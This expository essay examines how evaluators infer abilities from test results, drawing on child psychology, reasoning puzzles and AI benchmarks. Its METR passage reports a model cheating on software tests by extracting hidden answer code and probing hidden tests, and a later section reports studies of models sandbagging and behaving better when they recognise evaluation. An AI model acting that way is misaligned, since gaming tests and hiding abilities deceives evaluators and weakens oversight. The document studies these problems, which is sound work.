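The reasoner's score on the altered questions gives an estimate of $a$. If it scores 85% on the published test and 70% on the altered one, then $m$ = 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The reasoner has memorised half the test, but its score falls by only 15 points because it would have solved 70% of the memorised questions anyway.

This calculation assumes that the altered questions are as hard as the originals and that the memorised ones are no easier or harder than the rest. If the alterations alone lower accuracy by 5 points, the reasoner would have scored 75% on the originals without memorising, and the estimate of $m$ drops to 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. The evaluator can measure this effect by giving both versions to reasoners that can't have seen the published test. If they also do worse on the altered version, it is probably harder.

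Changing the numbers in a question exposes a reasoner that remembers answers, but not one that remembers a recipe for each type of question. To detect the second kind, the evaluator has to alter the question so that the familiar recipe fails. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If we change the puzzle to say that the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A reasoner that still answers 5 cents has probably recognised the puzzle without working through it. The new version is easier than the original, so its difficulty doesn't explain the mistake. But the reasoner may only have misread the question, so one such mistake doesn't show that it can't do the sum.

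Whether memory counts as a shortcut depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. It does in a test of mathematical reasoning, but in a test of resource management, recalling a reliable answer may be the best choice because it leaves more time for unfamiliar questions. The evaluator should then check whether the reasoner notices when a question has changed enough to need fresh thought.

### When the task asks too little

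A reasoner can also pass without a trick if the task doesn't require the ability. If people who never took a course can answer an exam question on it, a student's right answer is weak evidence of what the course taught them. The examiner can't tell from the student's paper alone that people who never took the course could answer the question.

*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines which "skills" a given AI model no longer needs. Skills are documents that programmers publish to explain how to do a certain kind of work. They are written for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers withheld a skill, gave the model a task designed to require it, and scored the result from 0 to 1. A high score could mean that the model already had the ability, or that the task was easy for anyone.

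To separate these explanations, they tested three other models on the same task, with and without the skill. They trusted the task only if

$$\max_{w}\,(A_w - U_w) > 0.1,$$

where $A_w$ is the score of another model $w$ with the skill and $U_w$ is its score without it. If the skill helps at least one of the others, the task calls for something that the skill provides and that not every model already has. The researchers call this check a validity gate. It admitted 844 of 1,165 tasks, or 72.4%. Among tasks where the first model had scored at least 0.8 without the skill, it admitted only 52.6%. Nearly half of the apparently impressive results therefore came from tasks on which the skill gave none of the other models a clear benefit.

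A task can fail the check because the other models all have the ability already or because the skill is badly written, so failure doesn't prove that the task is too easy. Wang and colleagues recommend treating the result as inconclusive and writing a new task. Fewer high-scoring tasks passed with the strongest of the three comparison models (101) than with the other two (114 and 116). If all the comparison models are strong, tasks that do require the ability may fail, so the researchers advise including a weaker one.

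Passing the check also doesn't mean every part of a task tests the ability. The researchers scored each task on a list of separate requirements and kept those that seemed to depend on the skill, but all four models met 10% of these requirements on every run without the skill. For instance, one skill included an instruction for programmers to avoid a certain lazy way of labelling data, which the models avoided anyway.

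Comparing one model's scores with and without help is not enough either. Wang and colleagues found 82 skills where the model scored a perfect 1 both ways and 18 where it scored 0 both ways, so the difference was zero in all 100 cases. Similarly, an evaluator who looks only at how much a score changes when questions are altered can't tell a robust reasoner from one that fails both versions.

Repeating a task can make the evidence look better than it is. When Wang and colleagues ran the same task again, the average of three runs had a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. When they used a second task written for the same skill, the reliability was 0.41. Much of what looked like a stable ability was specific to one task.

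### Three estimates from the same runs

A reasoner can also find shortcuts that the evaluator did not intend. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to mark its work.

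The estimate depends enormously on how METR counts the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

When a model cheats on a task, METR's standard practice is to count the attempt as a failure. This withholds credit for work the model didn't do, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for software work when it only found the answer. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. It also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, of which METR had few. The Decoder's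 *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that only five of the 228 tasks in the set are meant to take 16 hours or more.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. The runs with cheating can't show what the model would have done without the loopholes. To find out, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes and set the same tasks again, much as Pfungst gave the horse sums that no person present knew.

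## When does failure show that an ability is missing?

METR counts a run as a failure when the model cheats, which can hide an ability to do the work honestly. Ordinary failures can hide abilities too. A student who knows a lot about the French Revolution can fail an essay on it because she writes slowly. Nearly every task has auxiliary demands, which are requirements besides the ability the evaluator wants to test, such as remembering the instructions or answering in a set format. A reasoner that can't meet them fails whether or not it has the ability.

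### Where will Sally look?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether auxiliary demands explain a mistake that three-year-olds make. In the best-known version of the test, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. An experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Children from about the age of four say the basket, but younger children say the box. As *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* recounts, many researchers concluded that children can't represent false beliefs until they are at least four.

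Infants seem to do better on false-belief tests when nobody asks them anything. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, showed infants a woman hiding a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach where she had left it.

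On the masking account, three-year-olds understand false beliefs but fail the question about Sally because answering it makes too many other demands on them. They have to produce a response and hold back the first answer that comes to mind, which is where the marble really is. In support of this account, *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* cites evidence that working memory and inhibitory control contribute to success on the traditional test.

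The pass rate alone can't confirm this. If a share $u$ of three-year-olds understand false beliefs, and a share $d$ of those can also meet the test's other demands, the share who pass is $u \times d$. A 20% pass rate could mean that 80% understand false beliefs and a quarter of those can meet the other demands, or that only 25% understand false beliefs and four in five of those can meet the other demands.

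*Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* contrasts the masking account with the view that children's concepts change at around four. The infants' success is hard to reconcile with that view, unless the looking tests require a different ability from the question about Sally. Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed such a difference in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?* They suggested that infants have a fast, inflexible system that tracks where a person last encountered an object, and that older children also have a slower, flexible system that represents beliefs as such.

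Only the masking account predicts that younger children will pass the traditional test once an experimenter removes enough of its other demands. In *Two-and-a-Half-Year-Olds Succeed at a Traditional False-Belief Task with Reduced Processing Demands*, Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) gave two-and-a-half-year-olds practice at answering "where" questions and had a character take the object away, so that its real location was no longer a tempting answer. Most of the children then passed.

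If task demands can mask an ability, then adding demands should also cause failure on a looking test. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard a picture-book story about a character with a false belief, then saw two pictures, only one of which matched that belief. The children looked longer at the matching picture when the story was clear, but when its wording was ambiguous, only those with the best verbal skills did.

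The two-system account predicts a limit that easier tests won't remove. A system that only tracks where people last encountered objects can't represent that someone has mistaken one thing for another. Low and Watts (2013) tested this in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*. Children and adults looked in the right place when a man was wrong about where an object was, but not when he was wrong about what it was. Older participants could still answer correctly in words. However, an experiment with infants of 14 to 18 months found that they took account of what someone told a mistaken person, which suggests more flexibility than the simple system should have.

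None of these experiments is decisive. Taking the object away makes the question easier, but it may also let a child answer correctly by naming a place that the story mentioned, without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Removing auxiliary demands from a test can therefore introduce a shortcut. Some of the looking results have also been hard to reproduce. Kulke and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, tried to replicate four influential tests that record where people look in anticipation. They succeeded with only one, and that one also failed after they removed confounding features. Three-year-olds' wrong answers about Sally are therefore weak evidence that they lack the concept of a false belief, but psychologists have not established that infants have it.

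### When the excuse is part of the ability

The masking account treats memory and inhibition as obstacles that hide a child's competence from the evaluator. *Competence and performance revised* (2025) objects that psychologists sometimes misuse this account. A child who hears "Where will Sally look?" has to infer what the adult wants to know, and might think the question is about where the marble is. This inference is more than a performance factor, even though it concerns conversation and not belief. The same habits of inference affect what children attend to and learn from when other people talk about minds, so they can shape the understanding children later develop.

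The paper therefore distinguishes synchronic performance factors, which affect only how well a test reveals competence at the time, from diachronic ones, which affect how the competence develops. Noise in the testing room is synchronic, so if the experimenter closes the window, the child's existing ability should show at once. Misreading questions can be diachronic. A child who has misread such questions for a year may have learned less about beliefs, so changing the conversation on the day of the test may not be enough.

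In a test of resource management, even running out of time may be no excuse, because handling that limit is part of the competence.

### Can people lack the competence to reason?

L. Jonathan Cohen made the boldest use of the distinction in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists had documented mistakes that most people make. In Peter Wason's selection task, for example, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

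Cohen argued that no such result could show that ordinary people's reasoning competence is faulty. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We can justify a standard of good reasoning only by appeal to considered judgements about which inferences are acceptable, which we organise into general principles.
2. A theory of people's reasoning competence has to account for the same judgements, much as a grammar has to account for speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable.
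3. The standard and the competence therefore have the same source and can't come apart.
4. When people go wrong in an experiment, the fault must lie elsewhere.

He offered several possible explanations for the apparent errors. Participants might have fallen for a cognitive illusion, similar to an optical one, or they might not have learned the relevant mathematics. The experimenters might also have applied the wrong standard, or misapplied the right one, and seen a fallacy where there was none.

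Stein's *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* examines a version of this argument in which both the standard and the competence come from reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Stein argues that the argument fails because this process can be narrow or wide. In the wide process, people also take account of scientific and philosophical theories, including probability theory. That could justify good standards, but competence can fall short of them because they may correct judgements that people would otherwise keep making. In the narrow process, people consult only their own judgements and principles. Competence might match the result, but the result might not be a good standard.

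The gambler's fallacy shows why. Suppose that people in a community still believe, after careful reflection, that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads. On the narrow version, this belief would be part of good reasoning for them. But they would be willing to bet on tails at slightly worse than even odds, and would lose money in the long run.

Cohen's argument makes it impossible to show by experiment that people's competence is faulty. If people withdraw an answer on reflection, it counts as a slip, and if they stand by it, either the experimenter used the wrong standard or the people lacked education. He would not have minded, since he meant the argument to be conceptual. But an evaluator who reasons this way about a particular person can never discover that the person reasons badly. To keep the claim of competence testable, the evaluator has to name the interfering factor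 in advance and predict that removing it will remove the error.

If the abstract letters and numbers in the selection task cause an illusion, familiar material should help. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, asked students to check the rule that people drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters chose the right cards, and none did so with an abstract rule. Masking would explain this, but so would a separate ability to spot people who break social rules. The choice between these explanations is much the same as with Sally's marble.

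### Eight disks

A similar dispute arose over language models in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, the solver ferries actors and their agents across a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

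Shojaee and colleagues examined 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more, which might be a sign of reduced effort. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

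Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had measured something other than reasoning ability. In Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and each move takes about ten tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces) to write. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, so the full list of moves for thirteen disks did not fit within the models' limit of 64,000. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved.

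Shojaee and colleagues have since revised the paper, dropping the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result still holds. An eight-disk Hanoi puzzle fits easily within the limit, but the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. Most also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves.

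Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit, but argues that the models chose to stop because they expected a long answer. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with fifteen disks, they nearly always succeeded. He ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. The program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it.

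Other researchers removed the need for one long answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks. It did far better on solvable River Crossing puzzles, and reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that held three, which leave very few ways to cross. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a model made Hanoi moves one by one and saw the new position after each, but this did not delay the collapse in its accuracy.

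### Small errors over many moves

A model's performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing $t$ moves is $p^t$. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles $t$.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
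|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to argue that the models could plan but made mistakes in execution. They tested execution separately by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. The models needed no plan, but many still lost track. When models didn't write out their working, they also made more mistakes if they could see their earlier ones, so the real chance of success fell faster than $p^t$. Among models that reasoned first, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps in a single turn and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

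Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that $p^t$ fitted their data badly and derived another curve. They assume that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until one pushes it to a wrong token. The curve depends on a noise rate $r$ and on the number of directions, $q$, in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When $q$ = 2 it simplifies to

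$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the length of the task. With $r$ = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. They gave three models an explicit method for the Tower of Hanoi and relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed along roughly the predicted curve. A good fit doesn't prove that noise is the cause, and the formula failed completely for one model on ordinary addition until they made it follow a set procedure.

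Some errors are systematic. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied the strategy and had models make each move in a fresh prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare at every step. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. Majority voting over repeated answers couldn't fix those steps, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Letting the model look several moves ahead often fixed them, so even a consistent error at one step didn't show that the model was unable to get it right.

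*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the puzzle into single moves and used voting to catch errors. This is good evidence that language models can choose each move correctly, but the surrounding system kept track of the puzzle for them. Most of the credit for managing the long task therefore belongs to that system, so the result is much weaker evidence that a model could manage such a task by itself.

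Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp drops in performance across nine puzzles with newer models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, though GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro held up on River Crossing. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. The $p^t$ calculation in their own paper undermines this argument, because a constant, high accuracy per move also produces an abrupt fall.

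The original collapse was found in models from early 2025, and even the newest models in these follow-ups date from late that year. It showed that those models could not reliably write out long solutions unaided. Errors in execution could produce much the same scores as an inability to reason, so the result does not establish that the models couldn't reason. Whether they were right to stop early depends on how likely they were to finish correctly. A model that is right on 99% of moves is very unlikely to solve the ten-disk puzzle, so it loses little by giving up, unless an evaluator gives credit for partial solutions.

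### Failing on purpose

Some people try to fail. A person who claims to have lost their memory after an accident may gain compensation or avoid a trial by doing badly on a memory test. Psychologists can catch some of these people by showing them 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one, and asking which picture in each pair they have seen before.

Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and will get about 25 right. The probability of getting 18 or fewer by guessing is

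$$\sum_{k=0}^{18} \binom{50}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.032.$$

An honest patient who remembers a little will usually do better than a guesser, so the probability that an honest patient scores this low is at most about 3%. The most likely way to score this low is to recognise many of the right pictures and choose the wrong ones, so the failure is evidence that the person has the knowledge they claim to lack.

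Among 1,000 people who really remember nothing, about 32 would score 18 or lower by bad luck, so an examiner needs a lower score or other evidence before accusing anyone. Guessing produces a score of 15 or lower only about 0.3% of the time. A person who misunderstood the instructions and picked the new picture each time would also score far below chance, without meaning to deceive.

The test can't detect a feigner who scores about 25, because it compares the number of right answers with what guessing would produce, which is also about 25. More pictures wouldn't help if the feigner kept scoring at chance, because an honest guesser would do the same.

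Examiners can catch some of these people by comparing them with real patients. Tombaugh's *Test of Memory Malingering* (1996), which uses 50 drawings, looks difficult, but most people with brain injuries find it easy. Examiners therefore treat a score below 45 on the second trial as a warning sign. This cutoff catches many people who score at chance, but it relies on knowing how honest patients perform. People with severe dementia can score below 45 while trying their best.

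Evaluators of AI systems have less to compare with, since nobody has a large group of similar systems that are known to be trying. These systems can score below their ability. *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) reports that several models did worse on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) shows that developers can also train a model to perform like a weaker one.

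Models can also often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). These experiments show what models can do in conditions that researchers arranged, not how often models hold back in ordinary tests.

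### Why success and failure differ as evidence

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper one. If Ada solves a hard geometry problem without luck or a shortcut, she is at least good enough to solve it, but she may be good enough even if she fails. Her failure sets an upper bound on her ability only if she understood the task, wanted to succeed and tried.

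We can put numbers on the difference. Let $s$ be the probability that a reasoner with the ability passes, and $g$ the probability that one without it passes by luck or a shortcut. The strength of each result as evidence is the ratio of its probabilities under the two possibilities:

$$\text{success favours the ability by } \frac{s}{g}, \qquad \text{failure counts against it by } \frac{1-g}{1-s}.$$

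Suppose a reasoner without the ability has a 1% chance of succeeding ($g$), and the evaluator thinks an able one has only a 50% chance ($s$) because it may not try, understand or cooperate. A success then favours the ability by 50 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only about 2 to 1. If $s$ rises to 95%, a failure counts against the ability by about 20 to 1. If shortcuts also raise $g$ to 50%, a failure becomes stronger evidence than a success, counting against the ability by 10 to 1, while a success favours it by less than 2 to 1.

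Evaluators can do a lot to raise $s$, such as paying people for right answers and setting practice questions. In the test about Sally, experimenters also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, and discount the results of children who can't answer. Cooperation is harder to secure, because a reasoner that wants to fail can fail the practice questions too. Mahran (2026) argues formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can establish that a system draws a distinction, but can't establish that it doesn't unless the system cooperates.

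Asking more questions averages out lapses of attention, which come and go, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a reasoner that is holding back may do so on every question. If a reasoner that fails the first of a hundred questions by holding back would also fail the rest, the other ninety-nine failures don't help rule out holding back.

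## What does the pattern of results across different tasks reveal?

An evaluator can learn more from failures on different tasks than from repeated failures with the same cause, because rival explanations often predict different patterns of right and wrong answers. Sometimes a wrong answer shows how the reasoner reached it.

### One wrong rule

A pupil writes 52 − 37 = 25, 81 − 46 = 45 and 68 − 35 = 33. Only the last answer is right, but one faulty rule produces all three. The rule is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. In 52 − 37, the pupil takes 2 from 7 to get 5, then 3 from 5 to get 2. In 68 − 35, the larger digit is on top in both columns, so the faulty rule gives the right answer.

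The right answer also supports this diagnosis. Both wrong answers are exactly ten too high, as they would be if the pupil added ten to every answer, but then the last answer would have been 43 instead of 33.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, built a computer system to find faulty rules like this, which they called bugs. They wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. The system breaks subtraction into smaller procedures, replaces one of them with a faulty version, and checks whether the result matches the pupil's answers.

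More than one bug can match a pupil's answers. Another pupil might borrow ten for the units column but forget to take it away from the tens. For 52 − 37, this pupil works out 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2, and also writes 25. If the lower digit exceeds the upper one by $d$, the first bug gives $d$ in that column and the second gives $10 - d$. These are equal only when $d = 5$, as in both of the sums that the first pupil got wrong. More sums of that kind would never separate the two bugs, but 52 − 38 would, because $d = 6$ in its units column.

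| What the pupil does | 52 − 37 | 81 − 46 | 68 − 35 | 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 15 | 35 | 33 | 14 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 25 | 45 | 33 | 26 |
| Borrows without reducing the tens | 25 | 45 | 33 | 24 |

A pupil with either bug gets full marks on a test without borrowing and no marks on a test where every sum requires it. The score depends almost entirely on which sums the teacher chose, but a teacher who has diagnosed the bug can predict the pupil's answers to both tests.

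An evaluator with enough bugs to choose from can explain any set of errors. VanLehn writes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that pupils have a "surprisingly large variety" of bugs. Suppose a random slip has a one-in-ten chance of matching the answer a given bug predicts. A bug chosen in advance will match two random slips only 1% of the time, but if the evaluator searches a catalogue of 100 bugs, we should expect about one to match both slips by chance. The evaluator should therefore test the bug's predictions on new sums before accepting it.

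Brown and VanLehn acknowledge that the catalogue was deliberately ad hoc, because they wanted to describe any bug they found. They then tried to explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. In their theory, a pupil who gets stuck, perhaps because they never learned to borrow, patches the procedure and carries on. Swapping the two digits is one such patch.

*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; a different Burton) reports that programs of this kind had failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed. Those children may have been slipping at random, changing rules partway through, or following a rule that nobody had listed. So although a close match on new sums is good evidence of a particular bug, the lack of a match doesn't show that the child has no rule.

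### Which ability failed?

In subtraction, the wrong answer itself is informative. Often, though, the evaluator sees only that the reasoner failed, and the task made other demands that could explain the failure. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) give the example of an artificial agent that has to find a reward hidden behind a wall in a simulated world. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight (which psychologists call object permanence), remember where it went, and get there. If the agent fails, it could lack any of these abilities. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, it probably lacks object permanence.

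This method is called triangulation, and it can distinguish reasoners with identical scores. Suppose two agents each try to reach four visible rewards.

| Reward | Agent with poor eyesight | Agent that navigates badly |
|---|---|---|
| Large and near | succeeds | succeeds |
| Large and far | succeeds | fails |
| Small and near | fails | succeeds |
| Small and far | fails | fails |

Both agents get two of the four rewards. But if the next ten rewards are large and far away, we should expect the first agent to get most of them and the second to get few.

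Real results are messier, so Burden and colleagues use a statistical model called a measurement layout, which relates the demands of each task to a three-part profile of the agent. Capabilities are what the agent can do, in the same units as the demands, such as the distance it can travel to a reward. Biases are tendencies that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as a preference for turning right. Noise is whatever the model can't explain. Formulas called linking functions combine the demands and the profile into a probability of success.

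For simple tasks with visible rewards, the formulas are

$$N = \sigma\!\left(a - d\left(1 + \tfrac{b}{2}\right) + r x\right), \qquad W = \sigma(v - s), \qquad P = (1-\varepsilon)\,N W + \varepsilon\,\nu .$$

$\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Rasch model, which turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. $N$ is the chance that the agent navigates well enough, which depends on its navigation ability ($a$) and the distance ($d$). $b$ is 0 for a reward in front of the agent and 1 for one behind it, so a reward behind counts as one and a half times as far away. The agent's bias to the right ($r$) helps when the reward is on the right ($x = 1$) and hurts when it is on the left ($x = -1$). $W$ is the chance that the agent sees well enough, which depends on its visual ability ($v$) and how small the reward is ($s$). $P$ is the chance of success, with a share $\varepsilon$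 of noise, where $\nu$ is a constant based on the agent's overall success rate.

The formula multiplies $N$ by $W$ because neither ability can compensate for the other. An agent with a 90% chance of navigating well enough and a 20% chance of seeing well enough succeeds 18% of the time, ignoring noise. Averaging the two would give 55%, as though good navigation could make up for not seeing the reward. Where one ability can replace another, a sum or average is more appropriate. The evaluator has to choose between these formulas based on knowledge of the task.

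A computer turns the results into a profile by searching for the combinations of $a$, $v$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ that make the agent's successes and failures most probable, given a broad prior for each parameter. It fits each agent separately, so the profile doesn't depend on which other agents took the test.

Burden and colleagues applied the model to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 of its tasks. They knew nothing about how the agents worked. The profiles of mid-ranking agents were often imprecise. One agent that succeeded 54% of the time had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Another, Thursday, succeeded 30% of the time and seemed to have a strong bias to the right, but the estimate of its bias was 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.76, so 69 results were not enough to confirm it.

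To test the profiles, the researchers hid a fifth of the tasks from the model, had it predict the results, and repeated this 15 times with different tasks. They scored the predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the profiles gave better predictions than the overall success rate. Agents outside that range nearly always failed or mostly succeeded, so knowing which tasks were hard for them added little.

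### Good predictions from a wrong diagnosis

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues also tested the method on 30 invented agents. One team decided what each agent could do and simulated its results on 2,188 tasks, many of them about object permanence. Another team, which didn't know the agents' profiles, tried to infer them from the results. Its descriptions were right in around three-quarters of cases. The method was particularly good at finding the one weakness of an otherwise capable agent, such as falling into lava. For 21 of the 30 agents, it also predicted results on new tasks better than the agent's overall success rate did.

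Two of the agents had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. This shortcut worked on every task except some based on an experiment with chicks, where it led them into lava. The second team wrongly concluded that both agents had object permanence. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks could expose the shortcut, so the agents' failures on them hardly affected the estimates. Adding thousands more of the other tasks would have made the wrong conclusion look more secure.

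Another agent could find hidden rewards only in tasks that used cups, a limitation the model could not represent. The cup tasks were also the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the model attributed the failures partly to trouble with platforms. Yet its predictions for this agent were almost perfect, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for predictions based on the overall success rate. The new tasks came from the same collection, where object-permanence tasks still lacked platforms only when they used cups. Accurate predictions therefore didn't show that the diagnosis was right. Testing it would require cup tasks with platforms, or other object-permanence tasks without them.

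### Profiles from existing tests

Designing thousands of tasks around particular abilities takes a lot of work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead took 19,535 questions from existing tests of AI systems and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question required each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings of them hardly agreed. One was attention and inhibitory control, which is especially relevant to resource management. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that required one ability often required certain others too, and no amount of data can separate the effects of two abilities that always occur together.

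Even after merging, the evidence about some abilities was thin. Every question required language, for instance, but 97% required only a low level of it, so the results show little about how far that ability extends.

Prunty and colleagues combined abilities with a formula that can range from a plain average to a strict limit set by the weakest ability. Suppose a system exceeds a question's demand on one ability by two units and falls two short on another. Ignoring a constant that the model adds to every question, averaging would give the system a 50% chance of success, and the strict limit would give it 12%. The version they chose gives 21%, so strengths help a little but can't make up for a serious weakness.

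They tested the method on 20 invented systems whose abilities they knew. The estimated profiles had nearly the right shape, meaning that they showed which abilities were strong or weak relative to the system's own average. The correlation between true and estimated shape was 0.92. But when the researchers estimated the constant separately for each system, the correlation for overall level was only 0.12. The reason is simple algebra. In a simplified form, the model calculates

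$$z = \alpha + \text{combined value of } (c_k - D_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the system's level on ability $k$, $D_k$ is the question's demand, $\alpha$ is the constant, and a higher $z$ means a higher chance of success. If we raise every ability by one unit and lower $\alpha$ by one, $z$ stays the same for every question. No set of answers can tell these two descriptions apart. When Prunty and colleagues assumed that all the systems had the same constant, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98.

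That assumption was true of the invented systems. The researchers point out that they used the same model to generate the answers and to interpret them, so the test shows that the method can recover a profile if its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real systems. They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, which all seemed relatively strong on factual knowledge and weak on reasoning about objects. This comparison depends on how the abilities combine in real tasks, which they have not yet tested.

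### Patients with opposite problems

Neuropsychologists have used a form of triangulation for much longer. Suppose a brain injury leaves someone unable to do one task but still able to do another. This dissociation might mean that the tasks rely on different processes, or just that the first task is harder, so that mild damage to a process both tasks use disrupts only the first.

A double dissociation answers this objection. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., could repeat a short list of digits normally after brain surgery but could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits but learned normally over the long term. If long-term learning were simply the harder task, K.F. should have had trouble with it too. Many psychologists took such cases as evidence that short-term and long-term memory are separate.

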